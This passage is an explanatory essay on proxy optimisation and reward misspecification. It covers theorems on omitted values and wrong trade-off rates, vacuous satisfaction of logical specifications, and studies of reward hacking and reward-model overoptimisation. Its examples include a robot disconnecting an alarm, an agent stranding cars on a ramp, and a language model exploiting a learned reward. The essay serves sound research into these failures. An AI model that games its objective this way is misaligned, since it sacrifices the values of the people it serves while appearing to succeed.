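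A person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and increases with each of those J. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy reaches its maximum. If the proxy has no maximum, it grows without limit. The model doesn't otherwise depend on how the robot's algorithm works.

They prove in Theorem 1 that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. The robot would then score higher, so the process would not have settled.

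That need not be a bad result. Theorem 2 identifies when it is, using a condition called compactness. Ignoring the attributes' lower bounds, the condition requires that for every level u, the feasible states with a true value of at least u form a set that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under the theorem, compactness holds exactly when, for every level u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute, optimisation drives true value down to u or below if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

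The hospital example fits the theorem if the attributes are the logarithms of the hours. True value is then their sum, and the attribute for company falls without limit as c approaches zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also explain what makes compactness likely. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the change in true value per unit of the shared resource spent on it. Under some further conditions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. In the hospital example, each task's sensitivity is one divided by its hours. In the last row of the table, the sensitivity is 100 for company and about 0.22 for deliveries, so the robot is withholding time from company, where an extra second would do about 450 times as much good as it would on deliveries.

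The cases below change one assumption at a time to show the effect of each. In every case, the robot starts with three hours for each task.

| Assumption | Where the robot ends | True value at start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Company can fall to 0.01 hours | 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 3.30, −1.60 |
| Company cannot fall below 2 hours | 3.5, 3.5, 2 | 3.30, 3.20 |
| Company has its own three-hour battery | 3, 3, 3 | 3.30, 3.30 |
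| True value is a + b + c | 4.495, 4.495, 0.01 | 9, 9 |
| The robot stops when company reaches 1 hour | 4, 4, 1 | 3.30, 2.77 |

The large loss occurs only if all the original assumptions hold: the tasks compete, extra hours bring diminishing returns, company can fall very low, and the robot keeps optimising. With a two-hour minimum for company, the hospital loses almost nothing under the same incomplete proxy.

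Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. Suppose it started with 3 each of revenue and engagement quality and 6 each of diversity and well-being, a total of 18. If it shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1. In their simulation, every choice of two attributes for the proxy eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

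The loss in this example has a limit, however, because the constraint squares each attribute, so pushing diversity below zero would use up the shared resource instead of freeing it. Unlimited loss requires a good that can keep getting worse while still releasing something the robot can use, so it seems less common than the rise and fall.

### Other proxies and other conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the basic argument but thinks the model covers too few proxies. Neth points out that a proxy can include everything people value but combine those values too simply, for example by adding them up when some matter more than others. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) find a condition under which proxies that depend on every attribute can also be catastrophic.

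A proxy can also measure something that people don't value for its own sake but that usually accompanies something they do. A university department might count publications because good researchers tend to publish. Theorem 1 still covers this case, as Neth notes, because its proof requires only that the proxy rises with whatever it measures. If staff have limited time and only the count matters, originality and significance fall to their minimum. Optimising for the proxy may then remove the correlation that justified it.

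Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition, and that in one way it is too weak. In his example, there are two goods, x and y, and neither can fall below zero. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true value is x + y, and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy always ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both goods start at 3, true value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so designers can't use it to determine whether the proxy will leave them worse off than they are now. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do say that the lower bound has to be low enough, so the example shows a limit of their theorem, not a mistake in it.

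In another way compactness is too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we measure true value in Neth's example on a scale from 0 to 1 but rank the states as before, compactness fails, but the robot still ends up in the same corner and the people who started with 3 of each good are still worse off.

He proposes two replacements.

- **Minimal Balance** says that in the best feasible states, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never produces a best state.
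- **Actual Balance** says that some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

The hospital with a two-hour minimum for company shows the difference between Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. The best plan gives company three hours, so Minimal Balance holds. But if the robot starts with seven hours of company, Actual Balance fails. Optimising the proxy then raises true value from 1.95 to 3.20, though the resulting plan is still not the best one.

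Actual Balance comes close to assuming what it is meant to explain, since by Theorem 1 the states that count as worse under it include the one where the robot ends up. Its advantage is that designers can take a good they have left out and ask directly whether any gain elsewhere would make up for having as little of that good as possible.

Neth notes that Actual Balance needs only an ordering of states, not a numerical scale, and that the ordering may be incomplete. A hospital might be unable to rank some pairs of plans and still be sure that a day with 36 seconds of company is worse than a day with three hours. This kind of failure therefore doesn't depend on whether people can write their values as one number.

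### Holding still or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work, each under its own assumptions. Both proofs keep the compactness condition and also assume that true value and the constraint are smooth and have suitable curvature.

One remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the proxy measures true value with those attributes at their current levels, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. If the robot starts with 1 hour of deliveries, 5 of cleaning and 3 of company, it can move to 3 hours of each, which raises true value from 2.71 to 3.30. But if it starts with 1, 1 and 7, it can't raise true value, because the only useful change is to cut company, which it must hold constant. The robot would also have to avoid affecting attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit is difficult.

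The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a proxy or switches it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the robot could destroy a great deal of an omitted good for a tiny gain in the proxy before anyone reacted. The only safe choice would then be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes from omitted goods only what it can put into the goods in the proxy.

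Under that assumption, the proxy should contain the J attributes with the highest sensitivity. Small enough increases in the proxy then also increase true value. When deliveries, cleaning and company get 1, 1 and 7 hours, their sensitivities are 1, 1 and 1/7, so the engineers' original proxy is the right one to begin with. At three hours each, all the sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

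Combining the remedies is enough to reach the best state. At each stage the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Suppose it starts with 1 hour of deliveries, 2 of cleaning and 6 of company. It first trades company for deliveries until each has 3.5 hours, which raises true value from 2.48 to 3.20. It then trades deliveries for cleaning until each has 2.75 hours, which raises true value to 3.28. Repeating this process brings all three closer and closer to three hours each.

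Neth objects that anyone who could carry out this procedure would hardly need a proxy. It requires knowing every attribute's sensitivity, which means measuring true value. The proxy may also need to include each attribute at some point, even those the designers left out because they couldn't measure them.

The second point is more damaging. Nurses can often tell that patients are lonely, and so that company is now the most neglected good, without measuring true value. But if the hospital has no measure of company, they can't give the robot a proxy that includes it and can only tell it to stop. Neth suggests something close to this, which is one of several ways to limit optimisation. The system optimises the best proxy available, and people halt it when things seem to be getting worse. They then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling, though he concedes that harm may appear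 late or have some other cause.

### Teachers, contracts and vases

Economists met the same problem in employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In the main version of the model, a worker's costs depend only on the total attention given to all tasks. Attention therefore corresponds to the robot's nine hours, and paying more for one task draws it away from the others.

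The best contract can then be a fixed wage, even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The separate battery for company in the earlier table is this kind of repair.

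Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply these ideas to reward functions. It is easier to reward a self-driving car for a fast journey than for making room for other drivers. A weaker reward for speed may therefore produce better driving overall, and designers should sometimes leave out a reward they could easily include. But they can't rely on other motives to take over, as they might with a person. A teacher on a fixed wage may still care about the students, whereas a system whose reward never varies has nothing to learn from.

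Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard incomplete rewards as normal. A complete contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long thought that people can rarely write one. Nobody can foresee everything, working out the details is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Reward designers face similar limits, though with unsolved learning problems instead of unverifiable facts. People also sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate it when they know more, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's designers revise the proxy.

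Yet incomplete contracts usually work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take up an earlier example by Amodei and colleagues, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. Its reward depends only on moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. Courts, customs and the worker's reputation add implied terms to the contract, and both sides know roughly what those terms are.

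Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need AI systems to draw on such norms from outside their reward functions. They consider writing the norms into the system as impossible as writing a complete contract. They also explain why a general instruction to minimise impact can't replace the norms. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, and then nobody would mind a broken vase, unless it was sacred to those patients. The remedy of holding omitted attributes constant has the same problem, because it would protect the vase whatever was in the boxes.

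### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Logical specifications can fail in a similar way. Suppose a hospital requires that every alarm is eventually answered:

always (alarm → eventually answered).

A robot that disconnects the alarm satisfies this formula, because an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Logicians call this *vacuous satisfaction*. The hospital wanted alarms answered because patients might be in danger, but the formula mentions only the alarm.

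Answering every alarm satisfies the formula just as disconnecting the alarm does, but in practice a robot will sometimes miss one. Suppose it loses track of one alarm in a hundred, and there are 20 alarms in a day. The probability that it answers all of them is 0.99^20, or about 0.82, while disconnecting the alarm satisfies the formula with certainty. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore disconnect the alarm.

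Engineers who check hardware and software against formulas have known about this problem for decades. They use model checkers, which determine whether a model of a system satisfies a formula. Kupferman and Vardi (2003) explain in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a model checker can give a counterexample when the formula fails, but most give no evidence when it holds. If the formula requires every alarm to be answered, an engineer who reads "satisfied" can't tell whether the system answers its alarms or has no alarms to answer.

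*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes a test that Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed. A system satisfies a formula vacuously if engineers can replace some part of the formula with anything and the system still satisfies it. When that part occurs only once, testing one replacement is enough. In the alarm formula, engineers replace "eventually answered" with "false", so the new formula means that the alarm never sounds. If the system satisfies the new formula too, whether alarms are answered played no role in the original result.

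Kupferman and Vardi extended the method to richer formulas, to test whether every part of a formula affects its truth. This catches more cases, including some harmless ones. If a nurse visits every patient each hour and answers any alarm on the way, the alarm formula would hold even if "alarm" were replaced with "true", because the visits happen anyway. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, say that vacuous results often signal a problem in the model, its environment or the formula. An engineer still has to check whether a particular result does.

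The test can also miss a failure. If the robot answers the first alarm and then disconnects the device, the alarm has sounded once, so the version with "false" fails and the original result doesn't count as vacuous. Requiring the alarm to sound regularly would be worse, since the robot could satisfy that with false alarms. It would be better to name what the hospital cares about, as in "always (patient in danger → eventually a nurse attends)". Disconnecting the alarm doesn't make this formula true, provided the hospital has another way of knowing when a patient is in danger.

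### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Vacuous satisfaction is more dangerous when software uses a formula to build a system instead of checking one. In reactive synthesis, a program takes a formula and constructs a controller that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Few goals are achievable in every environment, so designers usually write "if the environment behaves, then the goal". For a delivery robot, this might be

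(always eventually the doorway is clear) → (always eventually a delivery).

A controller can satisfy this formula by parking the robot in the doorway forever. The doorway is then never clear, so the first half is false and the robot never has to deliver anything. The designers meant the first half to excuse failures outside the robot's control, but it also excuses failures the robot causes.

Requiring both halves to be true would rule this out, but that can be impossible. If visitors can block the doorway for as long as they like, no controller can guarantee that it will be clear, and the synthesis program will report that no solution exists.

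Researchers have therefore looked for something in between. In 2015, Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed ranking controllers by how well they ensure both the assumption and the goal, and building one at the highest level that the specification allows. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar and colleagues added the requirement that a controller always leave the environment able to fulfil its assumptions. The robot may then pass through the doorway but not stay there for good, and it is still excused from its goal if visitors never move. Their algorithm works for a widely used class of formulas called GR(1), and the extra requirement doesn't change how the running time grows with the size of the problem.

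Both repairs protect only what is in the assumptions. A robot that keeps the doorway clear can still wake every patient on the ward, because neither half of the formula includes a condition about sleep.

### The cheapest way to satisfy a formula

Many systems choose the lowest-cost trajectory among those that satisfy a formula. The formula takes priority, but the cost function decides between behaviours that the formula leaves tied, and it tends to favour whichever one devotes the fewest resources to goods that neither the formula nor the cost function includes.

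For example, the hospital's earlier rule about urgent samples ranks the staff's favourite policy equal to "always short". If the robot also minimises delivery time, it will choose "always short" and wake patients needlessly. The alarm formula has the same weakness. If answering one alarm takes five minutes, answering 20 takes 100, while disconnecting the device might take one.

Minimising costs can keep a robot from satisfying a formula even when it can't do so vacuously. Suppose the alarm has already sounded and the robot discounts future costs by a factor of 0.99 per step. A visit that costs 5 now costs only 1.83 if the robot waits 100 steps. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so the robot can always lower the cost further by visiting later. There is therefore no lowest-cost trajectory that satisfies the formula, and a robot that keeps postponing the visit never answers the alarm. A deadline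 solves this, although the robot will then tend to arrive at the last permitted moment.

To protect patients' sleep, the hospital could add a penalty to the robot's objective for every patient it wakes, but it would then have to choose a trade-off rate between sleep and the rest of the objective.

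## How wrong trade-off rates cause harm when no value is left out

Suppose the hospital finds a way to measure company and adds it to the robot's objective, so that no value is missing. The robot still has nine hours a day, and the true value of a day is still ln a + ln b + ln c, where c is the hours of company. But the engineers have to guess how much company should count, so the proxy is

ln a + ln b + w × ln c.

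The correct weight, w, is 1. A robot that maximises this proxy divides its hours in proportion to the weights.

| Weight on company | Deliveries, cleaning, company (hours) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 3.30 |
| 0.5 | 3.6, 3.6, 1.8 | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 4.29, 4.29, 0.43 | 2.06 |
| 0.01 | 4.48, 4.48, 0.04 | −0.11 |

Halving the weight does little harm, but with a hundredth of the correct weight, patients get less than three minutes of company a day.

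A complete list of values with the wrong weights can lead to a worse result than an incomplete list. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender, a proxy with only two of the four goods ended with a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20. A proxy that includes all four goods but gives advertising revenue 100 times the weight of each of the others would end with about 10.3.

### Proxies that rise with every good

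Cross and colleagues call this kind of objective a tradeoff proxy. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, true value, U, is a continuous function that rises with every attribute people care about. A tradeoff proxy, V, is any continuous function of the same attributes that also rises strictly with each of them. More of any attribute therefore raises both U and V if nothing else changes, but the two functions can have different trade-off rates.

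Cross and colleagues model an optimiser as something that shifts probability between states. With no power, it leaves the probabilities unchanged. More power never lowers the expected value of the proxy, and as power grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to states where the proxy is close to its maximum. They call a proxy η-catastrophic if every such optimiser, from every starting distribution, eventually brings expected true value down to η or below as its power grows, where η is some level below the best possible true value.

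Their Theorem 6.1 states that if the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less.

One half of the proof shows that maximising a tradeoff proxy always leads to the frontier. If a state isn't on the frontier, some feasible state has more of one good and no less of any other, so the proxy is higher there. True value therefore can't end up lower than it is at the frontier's worst point. For the other half, Cross and colleagues take any point on the frontier and construct a tradeoff proxy whose only maximum is there. This proxy can't always be a weighted sum. For example, no positive weights rank the balanced policy of four meals for each ward first, but a nonlinear proxy can.

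The worst point on the frontier is rarely the worst state possible. A tradeoff proxy can lead to the worst possible state only if the frontier includes a state that can't be made worse on one good without being made better on another. Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus-shaped region with such a point, but consider this "not terribly natural". Usually it's possible to make things worse in every respect at once.

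The main example is an AI agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant and prepares the meals. Its learned objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients mean fewer but more satisfying meals. By the theorem, some tradeoff proxy is highest when the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up customer satisfaction completely.

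For example, let a be satisfaction and b the number of meals, each scaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the frontier is the quarter circle a² + b² = 1 and true value is 2a + b.

| Proxy | Satisfaction | Meals | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b (correct) | 0.89 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| 1.8a + b | 0.87 | 0.49 | 2.23 |
| a + 2b | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.79 |
| a + 100b | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| b + 0.4a³ | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

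The last proxy still rises with satisfaction, but the first small amounts of satisfaction add so little to the proxy that the agent gives up satisfaction entirely. This is the worst point on the frontier, so no tradeoff proxy can cause more harm here.

As with an omitted value, the size of the loss depends on whether we compare the outcome with the best attainable state or with the starting point. If the restaurant starts with 0.5 of each good, true value is 1.5. Maximising a + 2b then leaves true value 0.45 below the best attainable but 0.29 above the start, while maximising a + 100b leaves it 0.48 below the start. Neth adds that finding the true utility function is worthwhile only if it costs no more than the loss measured against the best state.

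### Why the frontier's shape matters

On the quarter circle, small errors in the rate hardly matter. If we draw the true weights and the proxy's weights as two arrows, the resulting true value is 2.24 times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine stays close to 1 for small angles, so using a rate of 1.8 instead of 2 loses only about 0.1%.

In the next table, the true value is still 2a + b, but the frontier changes. The second frontier is the straight line a + b = 1. The third has the same two extreme plans as the others, each joined by a straight line to a corner where both goods are at 0.8.

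| Frontier | Best true value | With proxy a + 2b | With proxy a + 100b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | 2.24 | 1.79 | 1.02 |
| Straight line | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corner | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.00 |

All three frontiers include the plan with the most meals and no satisfaction, which has a true value of 1, so Theorem 6.1 gives the same worst case for each. The frontier's shape determines how wrong the trade-off rate has to be before the loss is that large. On the frontier with a corner, every weighted sum between a + 4b and 4a + b leads to the best plan. On the straight line, the agent goes to one end or the other as soon as the weights differ.

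Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. He argues that small errors have small effects when the frontier is rounded, but are likely to push the outcome to an extreme when it is flat. His example is a robot that doesn't know whether its reward comes from time on a left-hand square or a right-hand one. If it assigns the left a slightly higher probability, it goes there and stays forever. Armstrong thinks this is the right policy if rewards add up linearly. But with even mildly diminishing returns, the best policy is to keep returning to both squares. He suspects that people fear extreme outcomes because their own values have diminishing returns, so that twice as much friendship wouldn't make up for having no fun.

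The hospital robot shows how dangerous a flat frontier is when a proxy ignores diminishing returns. At the best plan of three hours per task, an hour of company is worth exactly as much as an hour of deliveries. Suppose the engineers therefore count hours, and set company very slightly too low:

a + b + 0.99c

This rate is almost exactly right at the best plan, yet the robot still cuts company to its minimum. If the minimum is 0.01 hours, true value falls to −1.60 or lower, as it did when the proxy left company out. The logarithmic proxy with half the correct weight did far better because it made company more valuable as company became scarcer. A commenter on Armstrong's post warns that misjudging how fast returns diminish can still cause a milder form of the problem, as the first table shows.

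### When a proxy agrees almost everywhere

Cross and colleagues also ask whether training could exclude catastrophic proxies by making an agent's values match people's in nearly every state. In their finite model, people give each state a value from 0 to 1, and training guarantees that the agent disagrees with them about at most a fraction β of the states. If people give no state a value of 1, a proxy that leads to the worst state exists exactly when β allows at least one disagreement. Such a proxy can match people's values in every state except the worst, which it gives a value of 1.

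Their example is a railway junction where an agent controls two switches and two trains are approaching.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

One of their optimisers multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × the agent's value), where k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If all four states start equally likely, expected true value falls from 0.5 to 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and training would have to get every one right.

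The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as the worst state, at least if people's values take three or more levels.

In the continuous model, states are points in a box with any number of dimensions. Training guarantees that the two value functions rarely differ by more than a small tolerance on randomly sampled states. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small the tolerance is or how rare the exceptions are. They build one by adding a spike at the worst state that is so narrow that sampling almost never hits it.

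According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, it would work better to limit the proxy's largest error in any state. If the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.05, for instance, the state it ranks first has a true value within 0.1 of the best. But a single narrow spike in the error breaks that limit, and ruling out spikes everywhere is infeasible, according to the post.

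Including the right attributes gives a different kind of protection, because wrong rates then do harm only when getting more of one good means accepting less of another. If the attributes at the junction are safety and the speed of each train, sending both trains straight is best on all three, so every tradeoff proxy ranks it first, whatever its rates.

Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one, and they describe the proxy with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. One candidate is a simplicity prior, which gives higher probability to functions that a short computer program can produce. But *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior*, a follow-up post, shows that the probability of catastrophe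 then depends on the programming language. It is almost certain in a language that reserves its shortest programs for a catastrophic function and almost impossible in another. A commenter on the post doubts that simplicity is the right assumption, since a learned value function may be about as complex as its enormous training data.

A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* notes that two reward functions drawn uniformly at random from a space of many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. This would make bad proxies normal, but the commenter calls the assumption of uniform random draws "extremely dubious". Two sets of weights that are all positive can't be perpendicular, so a proxy that gets only the trade-off rates wrong is at least closer to the true objective than a perpendicular one.

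### When several rates are permissible

Cross and colleagues assume that U is the one correct way to weigh the attributes. Neth sets aside the question of how to find a correct trade-off, because his problem arises even if one exists. Neither works out what happens when people's values support only a range of trade-off rates. The analysis below, which is not from either paper, uses a set of utilities to extend the restaurant example to that case.

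Suppose the owner's values support any utility of the form w × a + b with w from 1 to 3. Satisfaction then counts for between one and three times as much as meals, and no rate in that range is more correct than another. On the quarter circle, each rate has a different best plan.

| Rate w | Satisfaction | Meals | Utility at w = 1 | Utility at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
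| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 3.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 3.16 |

The plans for rates from 1 to 3 are all unranked against one another, because each is the best plan at its own rate. A proxy that uses w = 2 puts them in a strict order. The agent makes no mistake by following this proxy, because no feasible plan is better than the chosen one at w = 2, and so none is better at every permissible rate. The choice is still arbitrary, because a proxy with w = 1.5 would have been just as acceptable.

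The same is true of each step on the way. If a change raises the proxy, the new plan is better at one permissible rate, so it can't be worse overall. An agent that keeps to one permissible rate therefore never trades a plan for a worse one.

A proxy with w = 0.5 fails because its plan has lower utility than the plan for w = 1 at both ends of the range, and therefore at every rate in between. The owner can be sure that this rate is wrong even if they can't say which rate is right. But on a frontier with a corner, a rate slightly outside the range could lead to the same plan as one inside it, so an impermissible rate doesn't always do harm.

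Unranked pairs alone therefore don't cause proxy optimisation failures. Ranking them with a single rate causes such failures only if that rate is impermissible, either from the start or because circumstances have changed. Suppose a flood cuts off the town's other food supplies, and the owner's values now support only rates from 0.2 to 0.5. The plan for w = 2 is then worse than the plan for w = 0.5 at every permissible rate, even though the formula hasn't changed and still includes every value.

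The optimiser can also cause the change itself. Valuing an hour of company at 0.99 hours of deliveries is surely within any reasonable range when each task gets three hours, but no longer is once company has fallen to 36 seconds a day. Designers who check a rate against present conditions may therefore approve a formula that becomes unacceptable because the system follows it. This is probably a greater danger than choosing the wrong point within a permissible range.

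### Whether a fixed permissible rate is itself a loss

A critic could object that fixing a single rate, even a permissible one, replaces deliberation with a number, as a formula with w = 2 does. Wang holds that people in the position of Sartre's student are under pressure to deliberate.

This may be a real loss, but it isn't a loss in meals or satisfaction, because the owner might have deliberated and chosen the same plan. If people value deliberating for its own sake, the formula has left out a value, and the complaint is about that omission rather than the rate. Designers can also deliberate about the rate, as policymakers can when choosing a rule for allocating livers.

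If averages are what matters, alternating between permissible rates wastes some of each good whenever the frontier is rounded. An agent that alternates daily between the plans for w = 1 and w = 3 averages about 0.83 for satisfaction and 0.51 for meals, but with a fixed rate of about 1.6 it could have had 0.85 and 0.53 every day. The critic might still favour alternating because a fixed rate favours the same good every time. This suggestion is more attractive when the goods go to different people and the frontier is flat, because taking turns then shares the burden and wastes nothing.

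The objection is strongest on the ignorance account, where one rate is correct and the range only reflects what the owner doesn't know. A fixed rate of 2 is then probably wrong. On the quarter circle, the resulting loss is at most about 5% of the best attainable value, which occurs if the true rate is 1. On the straight frontier, a similar error can lose much more. If the true rate could be anything from 0.5 to 2, an agent that uses 2 serves no meals, and it loses half the attainable value if the true rate is 0.5. The owner would then have good reason to gather evidence about the rate and to keep the formula open to revision.

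## What trained systems do with incomplete objectives

In the restaurant and hospital examples, a known formula gives the true value of every plan, so it is easy to see why an agent went wrong. With a trained system, the same drop in true value could have at least three causes. The objective may omit a value, include it at the wrong trade-off rate, or measure it badly. One way to tell these causes apart is to ask which repair would work. An omitted value requires a new term, a wrong rate requires a new weight, and a faulty measurement requires a better instrument but no change to the values or their weights.

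### Nine proxies in four simulations

In an early systematic study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: driving in traffic, setting Covid restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents on each proxy, then scored them on a "true" reward not used in training. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

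For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents got a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop came suddenly at a particular network size. In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controls cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy measures average speed. Cars controlled by smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly, while those controlled by larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. This raised the average speed, because most of the cars were already on the highway, but it left passengers stuck on the ramp.

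The table sorts the nine proxies by mechanism rather than by Pan and colleagues' categories. They group both of the omitted values below with the proxies that measure a concept in the wrong way.

| Mechanism | Proxy | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trade-off rate | Traffic: penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Wrong trade-off rate | Traffic: penalty for acceleration too small | No |
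| Wrong trade-off rate | Covid: penalty for health costs too small | No |
| Wrong trade-off rate | *Riverraid*: too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Omitted value | Covid: no political cost | Yes, suddenly |
| Omitted value | Insulin: no price for the treatment | Yes |
| Faulty measurement | Traffic: speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Faulty measurement | Traffic: speed measured only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
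| None of these | *Riverraid*: an extra penalty for shooting | No |

True reward fell for one of the four proxies with a wrong rate and for all four proxies with an omission or a faulty measurement. This fits the earlier finding that the choice of criteria in a medical rubric mattered more than their weights. But the count is weak evidence, because the researchers picked the nine proxies by hand and a rate can be slightly or badly wrong. One "No" entry is also doubtful. The *Riverraid* agent's proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, and when the researchers trained the agent for longer instead of enlarging its network, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

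The Covid simulation is the clearest case of an omitted value. The larger network imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This was good for health and the economy, but it meant strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection, which could cause unrest. As in the formal model of omitted goods, the agent sacrificed something its proxy left out.

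Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were correlated would have given designers little warning of such problems. The two were positively correlated in every setting except the one that used speed instead of commuting time, and the correlation stayed high even in the agents that ended up exploiting the proxy.

### A reward model in place of people

Proxies that a network learns from people's choices are harder to study, because it would be too expensive to ask people about every answer a model might give. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It compared pairs of answers to produce 100,000 labels, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, treating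 the gold model's score as the true value throughout.

They optimised either by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, or by best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the new distribution of answers had moved from the original one. The standard measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and they wrote d for its square root. The gold score, R, then closely followed

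R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance in the first case and at about 2.7 times the peak distance in the second.

The table uses the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

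| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, the score peaks at just over 1,000 answers per prompt and then declines slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction at n = 60,000, which makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards.

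Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. The language model's size mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score, but both peaked after moving almost the same distance from their starting points. This differs from Pan and colleagues' result that larger networks exploited the proxy more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

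Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, each extra point on the proxy would raise the gold score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy might keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

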